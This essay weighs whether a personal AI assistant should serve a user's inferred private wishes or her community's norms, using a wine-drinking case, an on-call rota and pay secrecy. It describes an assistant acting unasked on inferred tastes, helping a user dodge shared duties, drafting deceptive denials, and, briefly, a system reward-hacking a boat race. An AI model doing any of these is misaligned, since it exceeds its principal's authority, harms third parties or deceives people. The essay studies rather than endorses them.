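# Whether an AI assistant should act on a user's inferred private goals or on community norms

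## How a private goal and a social norm come apart, and the three possible responses

A personal AI assistant is a program that acts on behalf of one person, its *principal*, and follows her instructions to do tasks such as ordering groceries, drafting messages and keeping a calendar. If it has a record of her earlier conversations and purchases, it needs fewer instructions over time because it can estimate what she wants. But people choose partly by taste and partly by the rules that those around them expect them to keep, and a person may keep a rule faithfully without liking it. An assistant with a good enough model of its principal's choices could therefore conclude that she follows a community norm in public but would rather not.

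An assistant in that position could quietly help her get what she privately wants, uphold the norm, or try to work out what she would approve of after thinking it over, informed and free from pressure, and act on that.

Researchers already model private goals and social norms separately. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate a population in which each person has an assistant that continually estimates their values. A separate variable represents the values that bring the most benefit in the user's group, and users whose values are far from these do worse. In *NormGym* (2026), a test environment for AI agents, each agent pursues its own goal in a community with an unstated norm. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most common way of training language models on human judgement, does not separate goals from norms. It uses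 people's ratings of answers to steer training, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that it treats a rater's deep moral commitments and surface tastes alike.

### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), ties social norms to what people expect of one another. Her opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, concerns situations in which people's interests partly conflict and all of them could still gain by cooperating. A rule for such situations is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

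1. They know that the rule exists and that it applies to situations of this type.
2. They prefer to follow it, provided that they believe enough others follow it (*empirical expectations*) and also believe that enough others expect them to follow it (*normative expectations*). For some people the second belief has to include the possibility of reward or punishment.

A *social norm* is a rule people follow on condition that they expect others to follow it and to think it ought to be followed. This condition makes the definition testable, because someone who stops believing that others follow the rule, or that others think it ought to be followed, should also stop wanting to follow it. Two other consequences matter for an assistant. A rule can be a norm in one group but not in another, so whether it applies to someone can depend on which group they are in. A norm can also exist even if few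 people obey it because they doubt that others do.

Laws carry formal sanctions, whereas a social norm may be enforced only informally, by anything from gossip to ostracism, or not at all. Habits differ from social norms because they don't depend on other people's expectations. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect their neighbours to, but nobody there wears a coat because the neighbours expect it. Moral convictions are harder to distinguish from social norms. A person who thinks killing is wrong does not wait to see whether others refrain, and in Bicchieri's account a moral norm demands, at least in principle, an unconditional commitment. Whether a rule is social or moral depends on the attitude of the person who keeps it. Abstinence from alcohol can therefore be a moral conviction for one member of a community and a social norm for another, and an assistant that has learned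 only that "these people do not drink" cannot yet tell which it is for its own user.

Even people who treat a rule as a social norm follow it for different reasons. Bicchieri names fear of punishment, the desire to please, and acceptance of other people's expectations as reasonable. The first two weaken when nobody is watching. For people who comply only because of possible sanctions, and for norms about private behaviour, she writes that "public endorsement of the norm may coexist with considerable private deviance". This is *quiet deviation*, breaking a norm in private while continuing to follow it in public. Someone who accepts others' expectations as reasonable may be tempted to break the rule, or even break it, and still think that she owes others and herself a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) reviews research suggesting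 that breaking an internalised norm, such as the norm against breaking promises, may take self-control.

Public compliance is a poor guide to which of these reasons a person is acting on. *Social Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) distinguishes a person's belief about what people ought to do from her belief about what others think people ought to do, and reports that often only the second affects behaviour.

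### Holding the two apart in a model

Bicchieri also expresses the idea arithmetically. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both defect, each gets 1; a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Under a norm of cooperation, a player's utility is her payoff minus *k* times the largest loss that a violation inflicts on anyone other than the violator. Defecting against a cooperator costs that person 2, so the defector's utility is 4 − 2*k*, compared with 2 for cooperating. A player with *k* below 1 defects. A player with *k* above 1 cooperates if she expects the other to do so, even though defecting would still pay her 4. The payoff and the influence of the norm are separate terms, and *k* is an example of a *norm weight*, the number in a choice model that represents how strongly a norm restrains a person.

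An assistant has to run such a model backwards, inferring its terms from people's choices. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) tested whether people do something similar when they watch strangers. The 200 American participants read about a diner who could return a tray or leave it, and a pedestrian who could drop a piece of paper or hold on to it. In each story, a bystander then had the chance to object. Participants judged how likely it was that a norm existed and what each character wanted. Their belief in the norm fell when the diner or pedestrian ignored it and rose when the bystander objected. Models with both a norm and individual desires predicted these judgements better than models with only one of the two.

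Such inference relies on the fact that everyone in a setting shares its norms, whereas a desire belongs to one person. If ten diners all carry their trays across the room, they probably don't all enjoy returning them, so their shared behavior is evidence about the norm. When one diner departs from the pattern, the departure is evidence about that diner's own desires.

Tan and Ong also found, however, that participants thought a norm changed what people *wanted* as well as what they did. This is evidence against the version of the model in which desires are independent of norms. In the littering story, the version in which norms shape both desires and actions also best predicted participants' final judgements. In the tray story, other versions predicted them better, and Tan and Ong suggest this may be because participants differed so much in how they thought norms work. The experiment is about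 how people explain behaviour, and those explanations could be wrong. But if they are right, a clean split between private goals and norms is a simplification. A person's *private goal* is what she would choose if the norm put no pressure on her, and an estimate of it from her behaviour may already reflect her community's influence.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, also separate private goals from social norms, but in artificial agents. Each agent has its own reward, from which it subtracts a penalty for breaking each possible norm, multiplied by the probability that the norm is in force. It learns those probabilities by watching the other agents, assuming that they choose higher-valued actions more often and that all of them may be following one shared set of norms. In the simulation, agents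 collect apples in an orchard beside a river that gets dirty, and the norms concern such things as over-harvesting, cleaning the river and paying the cleaner.

One newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five of 68 candidate norms. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn by trial and error had needed millions. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the norms in force, but only about a third of the norms it had accepted were real. For instance, because the others cleaned the river regularly, it concluded that there was a rule against moving when the river was very dirty. It also underestimated a real norm, the duty to pay the cleaner. That duty was hard to carry out, and the newcomer's confidence in it averaged only 0.4, apparently because it took rare compliance as a sign that there was no rule.

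The newcomer obeyed the norms it learned only because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had given it a high penalty for violations. They explicitly distinguish learning norms from being motivated to follow them, and note that a machine's designer can often settle its motivation. An agent with the same beliefs but no penalty for violations would understand the norms equally well and ignore them.

### Wine at fifteen dinners

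A small example shows what the second term adds. A user belongs to a community that abstains from alcohol. Her assistant has a record of fifteen dinners. She had no wine at the ten she attended with members of her community, but had wine at four of the five with other people.

Suppose the assistant pools the record. She drank at 4 dinners out of 15, so the odds are 4 to 11, and the natural logarithm of those odds (the *log-odds*) is about −1.0. Zero would mean an even chance, so this negative value looks like a mild dislike of wine. The pooled model predicts a 27 per cent chance of wine at any dinner, which is badly wrong at both kinds of table.

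The alternative is to let two numbers share the work:

log-odds of taking wine = *r* − *w* × *n*

Here *r* is her private reward from wine, *w* is the norm weight, and *n* is 1 at dinners with the community and 0 elsewhere. Her odds of taking wine elsewhere are 4 to 1, so *r* is the log of those odds, about 1.4. The community dinners need a small correction, because a count of zero out of ten would make the estimate of *w* infinite. A common one adds half a dinner to each side of the tally, which gives 0.5 to 10.5, or log-odds of about −3.0. The norm weight *w* is the difference between the two log-odds, 4.4. With these values, the chance that she takes wine is about 0.80 elsewhere and 0.05 in her community, which means the norm divides her odds of drinking by about eighty.

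The two-term model fits her record (none out of ten and four out of five) much better than the pooled rate does. A record like hers has a probability of about one in four under the two-term model, but below one in a thousand under the pooled rate. The two-term model has an extra number to adjust, but that alone would not account for so large a difference.

However, other explanations would produce the same fifteen dinners. For example, her friends elsewhere might press wine on her. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) calls separating intrinsic preferences from the influence of other people "notoriously difficult". The record also includes no evenings at home, so it cannot show whether the norm affects her only where members of the community can see her or wherever she is. The model predicts a 0.80 chance that she would drink at home in the first case and a 0.05 chance in the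 second.

The values *r* = 1.4 and *w* = 4.4 are estimates of what moves her, and even perfect estimates would not determine what the assistant should do. Since both describe her motives, the model doesn't justify treating *r* as the real person and *w* as something in her way. If she keeps the rule because she finds her community's expectations reasonable, the 4.4 is as much hers as the 1.4. That may not be true if she keeps it out of fear, but the estimates would be the same in both cases.

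### Three cases

In the wine case, the user might like a bottle delivered to her home, and her assistant already handles the weekly grocery order. The delivery would have no obvious downside for anyone else.

The on-call case is less innocent. A team shares a rota for answering alarms at night, and one employee accepts it in every meeting. His assistant manages his calendar and has a record of trips and appointments that repeatedly fall in the weeks when he is on call. He seems to want to dodge the rota, and his public agreement looks like *preference falsification*, which means displaying, under social pressure, a preference one does not hold. Each night he avoids falls to a colleague. This closely fits the situations in which Bicchieri thinks people need norms. Each member of the team would do best by skipping his own turns while the rest serve theirs, but all of them would do badly if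 everyone tried it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a rival account by Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood, in which the central function of norms is to make people accountable to each other. On that account, his colleagues would have a claim on him that goes beyond being used to him turning up.

In the pay case, an employee works in an office where nobody, including her, discusses salaries. In private, she reads salary surveys and asks her AI assistant whether her pay is low for the job. She seems to want to compare her pay with her coworkers'. Doing so might help them rather than harm them, because anyone the firm underpays would have a chance to find out.

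All three users follow a norm in public and appear to want something else, so a model with one number for the private reward and another for the norm could treat them identically. The cases differ in how the assistant's action would affect *third parties*, meaning affected people who are not its principals. In the wine case, it is hard to find anyone whom a delivery would hurt. If the assistant helped the employee on the rota, his colleagues would have to cover the nights he got off. Colleagues of the employee with the salary surveys might thank her.

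### What the assistant could do

An assistant can serve the private goal just by staying silent. If the wine drinker buys a bottle herself and the receipt passes through her inbox, the assistant can avoid mentioning it to her or in a calendar or shopping list that she shares with others. It can go further and include wine among the suggestions for Friday's order, leaving the choice to her. Or it can put a bottle in the basket without being asked. People who would defend the silence might well object to adding the bottle, though both rest on the same estimate of her tastes. For the employee on the rota, the assistant could similarly say nothing about the pattern in his calendar, suggest a trip that happens to fall in his on-call week, or book the trip.

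An assistant can uphold the norm more or less forcefully. It can remind the user that a trip on those dates overlaps with his turn on the rota. It can decline to help, for instance with drafting a false excuse for his team. At the extreme, it can report him to whoever runs the rota, which would turn his own assistant into an informant. The assistant can also uphold the norm through limits set in advance. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* describes a proposal called "personalisation within bounds", under which people may tune a model to their liking as long as they do not go against certain community values or rules. An assistant with such limits would decline without having to notice what its user privately wanted.

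The remaining response relies on *reflective endorsement*, a person's approval of one of her own desires after informed and unpressured thought. The obvious way to learn what a user endorses is to ask, but she may not have formed a view until she is asked. Bicchieri imagines a man who tells the truth almost automatically and is asked whether he would still do so in a world where people systematically lie. He has probably never considered it, and he may discover only then that his honesty depended on other people's. A user who has abstained at ten dinners without a thought might likewise have no settled view until somebody raises the matter. The assistant could instead predict what she would conclude if she thought it over, and act on that without asking her. This spares her an awkward conversation, but the assistant would then be guessing both what she desires and whether she would endorse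 that desire.

Each of these degrees means something slightly different when the user has made an explicit request. Suppose she writes, "Add a bottle of red to Friday's order." The assistant no longer needs *r* or *w* to know what she wants, and only has to decide whether there is a good reason to refuse. When the assistant infers a wish instead, its estimate has to be correct, and it has to hold when she eats at home as well as at other people's tables. She also has to want the assistant to act on it, and she could want wine without wanting that. A request can also conflict with the estimate. If she asks the assistant to keep alcohol out of its suggestions, the record of the five dinners is still evidence that she likes wine, but she has told the assistant not to suggest it.

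A request settles less in the on-call case. When the employee writes, "Find me a way out of Thursday night", his private goal is clear, but if he gets out of it, a colleague still has to answer the alarm.

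## The case for serving the user's private goal

The argument for serving a private goal is easiest to assess in the wine case, where nobody else has to make up for what the user does. The assistant works for the user. If she follows the norm only because of pressure, she gives something up at every community dinner. What she drinks alone at home is her own business. So an assistant with a good estimate of her tastes should help her satisfy them, and doesn't need to consult the community.

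### Mill on custom

*On Liberty* (1859) is the classic liberal defence of the idea that a user's private conduct is her own business. Mill thinks other people's customs deserve some deference as evidence of what their experience has taught them, but can't settle how a person should live. Their experience may have been too narrow, or they may have misread it. Even if they read it correctly, the custom may not suit her, since customs are made for ordinary circumstances and ordinary characters. And if she follows a good custom that does suit her merely because it is the custom, she doesn't exercise her own judgement.

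Whether a norm serves someone can depend on her circumstances. In an office where nobody discusses pay, silence may suit employees whom the firm pays fairly. But it is bad advice for an underpaid employee, and following it won't help her find out that she is underpaid.

Mill also wants people to be free to make "experiments of living", so that practice can show what different ways of life are worth, provided they do so at their own risk and without injury to others. That condition matters more for the on-call rota than for the wine. He writes that people who too often did as they liked risked more than disparaging remarks, because their relatives might have them declared insane and take their property. An abstaining community is unlikely to go that far, but it may stop inviting her to dinner if it learns about the wine, and a quiet delivery helps her avoid that.

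Even so, Mill supports quiet help less than he might seem to. He values nonconformity partly because other people can see it, and says that in an age of conformity "the mere example of nonconformity" is a service. If nobody else knows about the bottle, the user may learn something about her own tastes, but she sets no example from which the community could learn whether its rule is worth keeping.

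Mill's complaint about unused judgement also applies to an assistant that puts a bottle of wine in the basket unasked. He imagines machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for them, because what people are like matters as well as what gets done. If the user drinks the wine because the assistant chose it using a model of her tastes, she has exercised her judgement no more than when she abstained because everyone else did. On Mill's view, the assistant should let her decide whether to add the wine.

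### A machine whose only objective is what the person wants

AI researchers have formalised the claim that the assistant works for its user. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but at the start only the person knows what that is. The robot therefore does best by learning her preferences from her behaviour and acting on them. Researchers now call such games *assistance games*. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) bases three design principles on this idea: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

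A human agent, such as a broker or a housekeeper, has interests of her own, so her employer must give her reasons to put his first. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, note that an AI agent, by contrast, shares its designer's goal, at least in principle, because the designer sets it. But if the reward the AI pursues differs from what the person values, the two end up working against each other, and each may gain at the other's expense.

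An assistant that upheld the norm against the wine drinker's wishes could put her in that position. She would have a reason to pay for her wine in cash and keep dinners with certain friends off her calendar. The assistant would then know less about her and probably become worse at tasks unrelated to wine.

In an assistance game, the norm matters only if the user minds breaking it or the machine also serves other people who care about it. Russell thinks a machine should take other people into account, because one loyal only to its owner would look for ways to benefit her at everyone else's expense. A home delivery hardly raises that worry, unless the machine also has to consider her relatives' wish that she never drink.

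It is less clear which of the user's preferences the machine should satisfy. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise the view that aligning a system with one person means satisfying her preferences as fully as possible. They argue that attempts to do this by learning a person's "rewards" treat her preferences as fixed, complete and independent of context and of other people. The wine drinker's preferences, by contrast, depend on both the context and other people.

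The choice model from the fifteen dinners makes the difficulty concrete. It is a simple case of a common model in machine learning, *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of a choice *c* rises with its expected utility *U*(*c*):

P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* × E[*U*(*c*)])

The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks the option that is better for her. When *β* is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option. If *β* is 1, the log-odds of taking wine equal the utility of wine minus the utility of going without. For this user the difference is *r* − *w* × *n*, which is 1.4 among her friends and about −3.0 at a community dinner.

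An assistant that maximised this utility would not slip her wine in a teacup at a community dinner, because the norm outweighs her taste. It would have a bottle delivered to her home only if the norm stopped influencing her choices when nobody was watching. So the assistance-game view doesn't by itself imply that the assistant should serve the private goal, which is *r* alone. That conclusion also requires assuming that *w* measures pressure on the user rather than anything she values, and that the assistant should therefore discount it. The fifteen dinners can't show whether this assumption is true.

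Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards appropriate to their social roles, which for a general-purpose assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. They also want everyone with a stake in these standards to help agree on them, which might give members of the user's community some say over what her assistant may do. But people already have fairly settled expectations of anyone who acts for someone else, and many of these are part of the law.

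### What an agent may infer from conduct

Agency is the legal relationship in which one person, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of American agency law, an agent acts with *actual authority* when he reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated to him by words or conduct, that the principal wants him to act that way. Under section 2.02, this authority covers acts that the principal's communications specify or imply, and acts necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands those communications and objectives when he decides what to do.

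The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, so software is not an agent in this legal sense. But courts developed these rules for people who must carry out someone else's wishes with incomplete instructions, and a personal assistant program is in much the same situation.

The user has never told her assistant that she would like wine at home. Under the Restatement, people can manifest their intentions through conduct as well as words, but for actual authority the conduct has to express the intention to the agent. A woman who accepts a glass of wine from a friend isn't telling her housekeeper anything about Friday's shopping. If he happened to hear about the glass, he would learn something about her tastes, but she would not have authorised him to buy a bottle. The same seems true of an assistant that knows about the glass only because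 it can read her records. It has evidence that she would like wine at home, but she has not manifested that wish to it.

Assistance games assume more communication than there is at the user's dinner with her friends, where she isn't trying to teach her assistant anything. In the 2016 game, the person knows that the robot is learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors showed that she may do better by choosing actions that teach the robot what she wants than by acting as she would on her own.

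Her past behaviour can still affect how the assistant should read an instruction. Under section 2.02, an agent interprets the principal's words and conduct as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the circumstances the agent has notice of. Suppose she writes, "Get something nice to drink for Friday, it's just me." An assistant that knew only which community she belonged to would sensibly choose sparkling juice, but one that also had the record of her past behaviour could reasonably take her to mean a bottle of red wine.

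She can also give the assistant authority gradually. If it suggests a bottle one week, and she accepts that week and for the next three, her acceptances are directed at the assistant. They would justify a standing order much better than the dinners would.

When the user has said nothing, the community's norm may fill the gap. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. The contract doesn't mention hurricanes, but neither party means to require delivery if one wipes out the crop. Shared institutions such as law and culture supply the terms that contracts leave out. In a community that doesn't drink, "do the weekly shop" could similarly carry the implied term "no alcohol". A defender of serving the user's private goal can accept this and still point out that an implied term is only a default, which the user can change with one sentence.

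Instructions also limit how far the assistant can act on inferred goals. An agent has to follow its principal's lawful instructions, whatever it has inferred about her tastes.

Agents also owe a duty of loyalty. They must act for the principal's benefit in matters connected with the agency, and must not use or pass on her confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to analyse problems such as loyalty and discretion in AI agents. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for disloyal human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret and operate at great speed and scale.

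The interests of the company that supplies a commercial assistant can conflict with the user's. If the company earns a commission on groceries, it makes money whenever the assistant infers that a user who abstains from alcohol secretly wants wine. It would then be hard to tell whether the assistant was serving her private goal or selling to her. This is another reason to give more weight to what a user has told the assistant than to what it has inferred.

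The comparison with agency law strongly supports keeping the user's confidences and carrying out her harmless requests, but gives much weaker support for buying the bottle unasked.

### Discretion and deception

Many people will object that quiet help makes the assistant complicit in deceiving the community. The user's relatives see her refuse wine and assume she doesn't drink, and the assistant helps her maintain that impression.

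In his essay "Concealment and Exposure" (1998), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that much of what people hold back from one another is not dishonest. His reason, quoted in Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies*, is that the conventions governing reticence are generally known. People don't expect their acquaintances to tell them everything they think and feel, and would often be appalled if they did. In one of Nagel's examples, reproduced on the blog Overcoming Bias, a man who has published a hostile review of a writer's book meets the writer at a cocktail party. They talk, a little stiffly, about real estate instead of the review, and avoid a fight that would have helped neither of them. Nagel thinks reticence also protects people's inner lives, which would wither if they were constantly exposed.

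John Gardner's review, *Nagel on Concealment and Exposure*, compares this strand of Nagel's thought to Mill's. It quotes Nagel's phrase "an anticommunitarian vision of civility". Nagel means that people should mostly leave one another's private attitudes alone. Gardner adds that Nagel knows people have also used appeals to privacy to cover up serious abuses.

Nagel's defence covers the wine drinker only if her community shares the convention. Where everyone knows that some members drink at home and nobody mentions it, she misleads no one by drinking water at dinner. Elsewhere, people may wrongly conclude that she never drinks, and she may well know it. But letting people draw a conclusion differs from setting out to produce it, and she may refuse the wine simply to avoid a row.

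The *Overcoming Bias* post is less charitable than Nagel about why people value privacy. It argues that the conflicts privacy prevents come mainly from other norms. If a norm requires a betrayed wife to end her marriage, a wife who wants to stay has to hide from everyone else that she knows. The post suggests that the core function of privacy may be hypocrisy. People who expect to evade a norm don't mind making it stricter, and they gain an advantage over those who can't evade it as easily. The post concedes that privacy can also protect people from norms that have become too strict. A user who drinks at home but publicly denounces drinkers could fairly be called a hypocrite. Her assistant could still deliver the wine, but should be much more reluctant to help write the denunciation.

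What does the assistant itself do to the community? Sissela Bok's book *Secrets* (1983) draws the line at lying. She holds that "every lie stands in need of justification" and that not every secret does. Mahon thinks this is too lenient towards secrets, and he separates several things that a person may do in a conversation:

- She is *reticent* if she leaves out something that the other person doesn't know and that she considers irrelevant to the purpose of the conversation.
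- She *keeps a secret* if she leaves out something that the other person doesn't know and that she considers relevant.
- She attempts to *deceive* if she intends the other person to believe something false.

Lying, in the usual sense, goes further than keeping a secret, because the liar asserts what she believes to be false. Mahon holds that reticence is permissible unless something else makes it wrong, whereas a secret always needs a justification, though a weaker one than a lie does. He reasons that someone who keeps a secret withholds what she would want to be told in the other person's place. He readily accepts many justifications, including a modest wish for privacy, such as that of expectant parents who don't want to announce their baby's sex.

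A discreet delivery involves no conversation with the community. The wine arrives in a plain box, and a neighbour who sees it learns only that a box has arrived. This is reticence at most, but it would become deception if the assistant had the shop label the box as olive oil. A shared household account needs more care. Mahon discusses Thomas Carson's view that withholding information can amount to deception when there is a clear expectation or promise that someone will provide it. If the user's sister pays half the grocery bill and relies on the account to be complete, leaving the bottle out would mislead her.

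Suppose an aunt messages the assistant to ask whether her niece keeps wine in the house. Her curiosity doesn't entitle her to an answer. Mahon points out that a passenger who won't tell a curious stranger in the next seat what she earns is only being reticent, whereas if she hides her salary from her husband, she may be keeping a secret. An aunt is somewhere between a stranger and a husband. If the assistant's silence counts as keeping a secret, the niece's privacy and the duty to keep a principal's information confidential are both good reasons for it. Mahon's complaint about secrets may not apply anyway, since the niece might be horrified if the aunt's assistant told her what the aunt drank.

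However, declining to answer can reveal the answer. If the assistant says no whenever there is no wine in the house and declines only when there is some, the aunt can work out what declining means. To keep the secret without lying, the assistant has to decline all such questions from relatives, whatever the true answer is. It also has to decline plainly, because a reply such as "She ordered grape juice on Friday", even if true, would be an attempt to make the aunt believe something false. Mahon recognises that people can deceive by being selectively candid.

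A denial is harder to defend. Suppose the aunt writes to her niece directly, and the assistant drafts the reply, "No, I haven't touched it in years." If the niece sends it, the lie is hers, but the assistant wrote it. She may enjoy wine and still hate lying to her aunt, and the record of fifteen dinners contains no evidence about how she feels about lying. An assistant working from inference should therefore never propose a denial. It could suggest "I'd rather not discuss what I eat and drink", which is honest, though the aunt may draw her own conclusion.

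The niece might ask for the denial herself. According to Mahon, most people think that lying is sometimes permissible, and a traditional justification is that the lie prevents significant harm to an innocent person. If she would face violence or lose her home if discovered, she has a serious case for sending the message and getting help with it. Avoiding an awkward lunch would not come close to justifying the lie. Whether her assistant would write it also depends on its developer's honesty rules.

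So the denial and the mislabelled box are deceptive, but the delivery and an honest refusal to answer the aunt are not.

### If the user values her restraint

She might still object to the wine delivery. Perhaps she abstains because she wants to be one of the people who abstain, or because she promised her parents. In either case, she likes wine but has decided not to drink it, so an assistant that helped her get around the norm would be mistaking a temptation for a goal.

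Mill's own argument leaves room for this. He thinks acting against one's own feelings and character makes them "inert and torpid", but he makes an exception where affection or the rights of others are involved. His complaint about conformists therefore doesn't apply to a daughter who abstains for love of her parents. Her commitment may also be narrower than the community's rule. A resolution never to drink in front of the others would be consistent with all fifteen dinners, and it would still allow her to keep a bottle in the kitchen.

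The record can't tell the assistant which commitment she has, if any, so defenders of the private goal can reply that serving it need only mean making an option available. The choice model shows why this is much safer than deciding for her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention *random-utility models*, in which the apparent value of each option varies randomly and people choose whatever seems best at the moment. In the standard version that produces the same choice probabilities as the wine model, having the option of wine adds ln(1 + e^*x*) to the value she can expect, where *x* is the utility of wine compared with going without. That amount is always positive. If the assistant decides on wine for her, the amount added is *x*, which can be negative.

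At home, *x* is 1.4 if the norm has no force there and −3.0 if it is as strong as at a community dinner.

| | Norm has no force at home | Norm is as strong at home |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant offers wine and she decides | +1.6 | +0.05 |
| Assistant decides on wine for her | +1.4 | −3.0 |

The offer has the higher value in both columns, and she loses nothing if the assistant has misjudged her. That is a good reason for the assistant to suggest a bottle rather than put one in her basket. Suggesting it also fits Mill's view that she should make the choice herself.

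But the offer can never do harm in this model, because the model assumes that people can look at an option and refuse it without being any worse off. Someone who struggled to give up wine may be much better off if nobody shows it to her. Even a user who would like a bottle might be disturbed to find wine at the top of Friday's suggestions, because she would realize that the assistant had worked out something she had never mentioned. If she shares the screen with her family, they would find out too.

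The assistant can make the offer less pointed. When she sets up the grocery order, it can ask which kinds of drink she would like it to suggest, and list alcohol among them as it would for any other customer. She can then order a bottle without confessing to anything, and if she doesn't select alcohol, she won't have to decline it every Friday.

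## The case for upholding the community's norm

The case for the norm is clearest for an on-call rota. Suppose five colleagues share one. Whoever takes a turn loses 3 units of well-being from lost sleep, and everyone on the team, including that person, gains 1. If all five take their turns, each ends up with 5 − 3 = 2. But an assistant that acts only on its user's private goal will help the user skip their turn, because they would lose 3 units by taking it and gain only 1. If every colleague has such an assistant, nobody takes a turn and everyone ends up with 0.

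Each assistant has correctly inferred what its user wants, yet all five users are worse off than they would be under the rota. The loss comes from how their wishes combine, so estimating those wishes better wouldn't prevent it. A norm of taking turns helps by giving each colleague a reason to serve as long as he expects the others to.

A custom can also preserve knowledge that no individual has. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of maize. People who depend on maize risk long-term damage to their health unless they soak it in an alkaline solution, which many cultures do, often without understanding why. An assistant that had learned only what a cook enjoys would treat the soaking as a chore and might skip it. A rule against drinking might likewise protect people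 from a problem that takes years to develop, and a record of fifteen dinners would not show it. Mill accepted custom as evidence of this kind, though he left each person to judge whether it applied to them.

### What an instruction leaves out

Norms also fill the gaps in what people ask for. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are unavoidable both in contracts for people and in reward functions for machines. People drafting a contract can't foresee every contingency, stop thinking about unlikely ones because doing so takes effort, and leave out terms that no court could verify. Designers of AI systems miss side effects, run out of time, and don't know how to turn some of what they want into a reward. When OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, the system learned to drive in circles, hitting the targets that earned points, and never finished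 the race.

Some of what a person wants is also much easier to measure than the rest. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, whose example is a school that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The teachers then spend more time on test preparation and less on skills that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. A personal assistant could easily have the same problem. It can count how often its user accepts a suggested bottle of wine, but it can't measure how comfortable she still feels at her parents' table. If its developer rewards it for accepted suggestions, it could score well while damaging something she cares about more.

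The main example in "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" is a robot that moves boxes. After the robot has learned a path across a room, somebody puts a vase in the way. If the robot's reward mentions only boxes, it will knock the vase over. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it. She expects that she would otherwise have to pay for the vase, lose future work or feel ashamed, so she reads her contract as though it contained a term about breakages. That implied term comes from her community and depends on the circumstances. If the boxes held medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, unless the patients believed it was sacred and that breaking it would anger the gods.

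Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want a machine that can work out which actions the people around it would treat as wrongful, whatever their norms are, and count that against those actions. They don't want designers to build one community's norms into the machine, a task they consider as impossible as writing a complete contract.

They call this "a distinct research program" from learning preferences. A preference belongs to one person, whereas a norm is a lasting pattern in how a group behaves. They add that when a group cares about a choice, a person's preference may itself depend on how she expects the others to respond. On this view, the assistant can't learn the community's rule from its user's dinners alone. It would have to observe how members react when somebody breaks it.

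Language models seem to be poor at learning a community's unstated norms. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, added a newcomer model to a group of two others debating difficult exam questions. The two established members followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and answered "No response." whenever the newcomer broke it. The newcomer had a reason to learn the rule because access to the others' reasoning improved its accuracy. Across 48 such rules, newcomers that had only a record of recent debates mostly failed to learn them, even when the newcomer was a frontier model. Adding a component designed to infer the rule helped, but how much depended on the rule and the model.

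The newcomers also mistook habits for rules. In one group, the only enforced rule was to include a certain symbol, but the members also happened to use a second symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The newcomer's description of the rule required all four. They kept copying habits even when Wynn and colleagues penalised it. An assistant with this weakness could see everyone drinking grape juice at the community's dinners and conclude that lemonade is forbidden.

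The experiment deliberately used rules that no model could have seen in training. A model would presumably do better with a familiar norm such as abstinence, but it would then be relying on what it had learned in training about communities of that type, which may not be true of this one.

### Rules with no obvious purpose

The rota has an obvious purpose. It is harder to see what a community gains when a member refuses a glass of wine, but Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, give an assistant reason to doubt that it gains nothing. They call a rule *important* if one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else materially, and *silly* if it doesn't. A speed limit is important in this sense, and a dress code is silly. They stress that silly rules may mean a great deal to the people who keep them.

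One example comes from an ethnography of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, which they smoke over a grill, and they keep the arrows warm. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine of them. One man makes much longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village. A machine that learned arrow-making by keeping only the steps that help an arrow fly would make arrows that were like his or worse.

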